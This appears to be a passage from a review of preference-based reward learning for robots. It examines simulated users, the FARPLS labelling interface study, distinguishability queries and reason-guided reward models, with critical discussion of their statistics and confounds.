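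As printed, the rule for joint effort makes the error rate depend on the order of the two clips, although the paper assumes that their order makes no difference. The chance of an error is 67% if the first robot's average effort is higher by 1, and 33% if the second robot's is.

The paper's closest substitute for human judges is a set of AI models that compare images. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. The robot still learned the task, with a final return of −201 (closer to zero is better). When the researchers reversed the same share of labels at random, the return was −2,237. An overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much a robot will learn. This may also be true of human errors, but the experiment doesn't test that, because different images may confuse people than confuse the models.

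### Which human patterns the simulations reproduce

The next table sets patterns from the studies of people against the simulated users described so far.

| Pattern in people's answers | Does a simulated user reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| More errors when returns are close | Yes, the probabilistic user |
| Occasional errors on obvious pairs | Yes, the mistaken user |
| Different people want different things | Yes, the users with personal weights |
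| Ties on some close pairs and a choice on others | Yes, users who follow the 2019 threshold formula, but not the *B-Pref* tie-giving user, whose cut-off is fixed |
| Skips on some close pairs and wrong answers on others | No. Mu and colleagues' user skips every pair with a gap below its threshold and answers the rest correctly |
| A preference for clips that leave the robot in a good position | No. All the *B-Pref* users look only at rewards within the clip |
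| Changes with fatigue, practice or new expectations of the robot | No |

The patterns missing from simulated users' choices are mostly systematic. Among the *B-Pref* users, only the short-sighted one can consistently prefer a segment with a lower return, and only because of when the rewards arrive. None can reject a higher-return segment because the movement looks clumsy or the robot is about to fall. A learning method could pass every *B-Pref* test and still fail with people who agree with one another and consistently prefer something the programmed reward doesn't measure.

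Researchers could add some of these patterns to simulated users with existing data. The delivery task provides fitted weights for how much people care about the van's position at the end of a clip, and a simulated user could apply them to any task where the robot's future prospects can be calculated. The fifty votes on each walker pair could show how often people choose "about equal" or "cannot tell" at each return gap. Researchers have rarely set a simulated user's errors from people's answers. Wilde and colleagues did so for their slider, using a pilot with three people.

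## Interfaces meant to make close trajectories easier to compare

A simulated user gets the return of each segment directly from the program, but a person has to watch two videos and notice how they differ. Some mistakes on close pairs may happen because people miss details, and a better interface might prevent those mistakes. *FARPLS* describes a labelling tool built for this purpose. The tool points out features of each movement and leaves people to decide what matters, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people scores that pushed them towards a chosen rule.

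### What twelve people overlooked

Before designing the tool, the FARPLS researchers studied how people compare robot trajectories without it. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, most of whom knew little about robotics, compared 36 pairs of videos in a plain interface. In each video, a simulated arm picked up one of six cans and put it in a bin. Participants then watched a recording of their own screen and explained how they had compared the videos.

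All the participants put safety or efficiency first, but some changed their criteria during the study. One participant thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. Then the robot picked one up, and the participant changed how much weight they gave to collisions. Others couldn't judge whether a path was long because they didn't know how much path lengths varied. Such participants' early and late answers can contradict each other even if each answer made sense at the time.

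Participants also missed details. One didn't notice the can bumping the table. Nobody could see how hard the gripper pressed or how much power the arm used, though participants said they would consider both if they had the information. The session took only 15 minutes on average, but one participant called it "incredibly tedious".

### What the tool adds to the videos

FARPLS chooses the order of the pairs. It groups the trajectories by their features and starts with pairs from groups users haven't seen, so that they learn early how much the robot's movements vary. Later, the order also depends on how similar the two trajectories are and how much people have disagreed about them.

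Buttons under the videos replay important moments, such as a collision, the pick-up, or when the can comes closest to the table's edge. A chart shows how a feature varies across the whole collection and where the two trajectories fall. The tool sometimes repeats an earlier pair, then shows a message that praises the person's care if they give the same answer or suggests a break if they don't.

The tool charts the feature on which each trajectory is furthest from the average, measured in standard deviations. The two trajectories may differ more on another feature. Suppose the average task takes 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1, and both robots take 8. Their closest distances to the table's edge are 15 and 25 centimetres, where the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 5. If nothing else is unusual, the tool charts the time, which is identical, instead of the distance, which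 differs by two standard deviations. The person can still find the difference with the replay button, but the chart draws attention away from it.

### Forty-two people with and without the tool

The researchers then randomly assigned 42 new participants to FARPLS or a plain interface, 21 to each. Both groups saw two videos side by side and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs, drawn from 30 trajectories, plus 10 repeats. The consistency score is the share of repeats on which the person gave the same answer as before.

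| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | 0.0046 |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 0.0017 |
| "How mentally challenging was it?" (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in own labels (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Easy to establish criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.025 |
| May have overlooked important details (1–7) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 0.89 |
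| Boring (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.042 |

The gain in consistency is one more matching answer out of ten. With groups this small, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 20 percentage points. The significant p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction. A two-sided test would still give clear evidence of a difference in consistency (p ≈ 0.009), but not in boredom (p ≈ 0.08).

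The workload result comes from a single question, and the data don't rule out that FARPLS made the task more than half a point harder on the seven-point scale. People who used the tool were about as likely as those who didn't to think they had overlooked something, although helping them notice details was one of its main purposes.

### Other explanations for the gain

The tool changed the display, the order of the pairs and the feedback, and the researchers did not test these changes separately. The feedback alone could have raised the score. Only the FARPLS group received messages after the repeated pairs, and people who think the system is checking how careful they are may try harder to repeat their earlier answers.

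The order of the pairs may also have helped the FARPLS group by giving them easier repeats. After the first 15 pairs, and then after every 10, the system draws one pair at random from all those the person has judged so far, so the earliest pairs are eligible for every draw. On average, about 3.5 of the ten repeats come from the first 15 pairs, which make up only 14% of the total. FARPLS tries to begin with contrasting movements, which should be easier to compare, while the plain interface showed pairs in random order. The FARPLS group's labelling times also rose slightly near the end, which the researchers think may reflect harder pairs.

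Researchers could rule out both explanations by giving everyone the same pairs in the same order, with the same messages, and varying only the charts and replay buttons.

### What the extra time buys

People took about 16 seconds per pair with FARPLS and 12 without it. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much more a learner gets from each answer.

The consistency scores allow a rough estimate of accuracy, assuming that every pair is equally hard, people make independent errors, and nobody calls a pair equal. A person who repeats their answer 79% of the time would then pick the better trajectory about 88% of the time, and one who repeats it 89% of the time would pick it about 94%. For the same return gaps, this corresponds to a β about 40% higher with the tool.

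In the earlier example of a hurried and a cautious customer, an answer with these reliabilities yields 0.47 bits without the tool and 0.68 with it. Dividing by the time per pair gives about 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute. By this estimate, the tool hardly speeds up learning if people's time is the limit. It is more useful when the number of pairs is limited, for example because each one requires running a real robot.

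The researchers did not train a reward function on either group's answers, because they considered the dataset too small. The study therefore can't show whether a robot would have learned better from the more consistent labels.

### Consistency that comes from the display

In interviews, 18 of the 21 people who used the plain interface said they had neglected power use, and 14 had neglected contact force. None had neglected collisions. People in the FARPLS group reported noticing all eleven features the tool covers. One participant said power use could help them choose between trajectories that were similar on more important criteria, such as collisions and smoothness.

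A display can create a preference between near-tied trajectories. Suppose someone doesn't care about power use and compares ten pairs that are otherwise equal. They guess when there is no chart, but when a chart shows power use, they pick the lower figure each time because it gives them a reason to choose. The robot starts with a 50% probability that this person cares about power, and assumes a return gap of 1 on each pair if they do. At β = 1, the ten consistent choices wrongly raise that probability to 98%, while an even split of guesses would lower it to 23%.

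The same chart may reveal a difference that matters to someone who pays the electricity bill. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a consistency score, especially if the chart appears both times a pair is shown. They could show some repeats without the chart, or ask people at the end to choose between robots trained on answers from each interface.

The way a tool measures a feature can also influence how people compare trajectories. FARPLS counts collisions, so a light touch and a hard knock each count as one. One participant asked for a measure of severity, since some collisions do no harm. Several others wanted to choose which features to see, but the researchers point out that people may not know at the start which features matter to them.

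### Asking which pair is easier

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, change the question instead of the display. In their distinguishability query, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024, the robot shows two pairs of trajectories and asks which pair is easier to tell apart. The person then says which trajectory in that pair they prefer and doesn't have to judge the harder pair.

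The first answer contains information about the strength of a preference, if people find a pair easier when its return gap is larger. Suppose the drinks robot shows one pair in which the routes differ only in time, by 4 seconds, and another in which they differ only in distance from the pan handle, by 10 centimetres. A customer says the second pair is easier and picks the wider route. If A and B are the wider and tighter routes, and C and D are the faster and slower ones, the two answers together imply

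R(A) − R(B) > |R(C) − R(D)|.

So this customer values 10 centimetres of clearance more than saving 4 seconds. Two ordinary comparisons of the same pairs would show only that the customer likes both speed and clearance, as most people probably do.

The strength of a preference matters when a robot has to take risks. To choose between a slow route and a fast one with a 10% chance of a spill, the robot needs an estimate of how much worse a spill is than a delay. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks where preference strength is critical.

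The query can still require close judgments. If the customer values 10 centimetres and 4 seconds almost equally, the two pairs will seem about equally easy, and the first answer will be close to a guess. An ordinary question about whether to accept a 4-second delay for 10 centimetres of clearance would be hard for the same reason. With return gaps of 3 and 2.9, for example, the first answer is unreliable, but at β = 1 the preference given next is still right about 95% of the time. The person also has to watch four clips instead of two.

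How easy a pair is to judge can also differ from how strongly a person prefers one trajectory. A viewer who misses a collision may call a pair hard to judge even if collisions matter a great deal to them, and the robot would then underestimate how much they care. The wording could add to the confusion, because people may answer differently when asked which pair is easier to "distinguish", as in the 2025 abstract, than when asked which is easier to "compare", as in the workshop version of *Comparing Comparisons*. *ResponseRank* (2025), which infers strength from implicit signals, points out that the distinguishability query requires people to assess the difficulty of their own comparisons. With a slider, people instead state the strength of their preference directly.

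There is limited evidence that people find these questions easier. The abstract describes the lower mental effort only as "expected". The plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons* describes the questions as easier for people to answer, but neither it nor the abstract mentions human participants or gives a measured error rate. The benchmark results support the claim about learning speed more directly than the claim about human effort.

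### Asking people for a reason

Asking people to write a reason for their answer takes more time, but it may make them watch more carefully. Jangir and colleagues report that it made crowd workers' answers more accurate, but they give no figures or comparison group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

It is also unclear what "accurate" means here, because the only pairs the paper describes as having known answers are the ten clear-cut ones in the qualification quiz. Improvement on those pairs would show that people were paying attention, not that they could judge close pairs better. The procedure could also have helped in two ways. Participants had to describe what each robot did before choosing, which makes it harder to skip a video, and the paper also describes an explanation of the choice itself.

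In their driving pilot, Basu and colleagues measured a higher β when people had to name a reason, but the questions also differed between the two conditions.

A learner can also use people's reasons for their choices as data. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of paths that a simulated off-road robot took around obstacles to a goal. For each comparison, people picked the better path and ticked one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path".

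The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choice and the reasons. The two predictions share an inner layer, so learning to predict "safe clearance" encourages the network to represent distance from obstacles, which it can then use to score paths. They also tested a penalty that keeps the learned rewards small and smooth over time and requires no extra input from people. The robot then learned from a mixture of the task's own reward and the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

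Each cell in the next table gives the robot's success rate, followed by how often three annotators preferred its paths without knowing which method had produced them.

| What the reward model learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 33% | 65% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 65% | 68% / 67% |
| Choices, with the smoothness penalty | 75% / 68% | 82% / 82% |
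| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78% / 67% | 73% / 80% |

Reasons helped a great deal compared with choices alone, but so did the penalty. With the penalty in place, adding reasons made almost no difference to the annotators' preferences, and its effect on success depended on the penalty's weight. The robot did keep slightly further from obstacles with both than with the penalty alone (1.99 against 1.80 at the lower weight, and 2.18 against 2.05 at the higher one).

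These results show what a learner can extract from reasons, not whether giving reasons makes people's choices less noisy. People ticked reasons as they made the choices in the dataset, so if doing this made them more careful, all four versions could have benefited. To measure that effect, researchers would need to add a second group that gives no reasons and repeat some close pairs in both groups.
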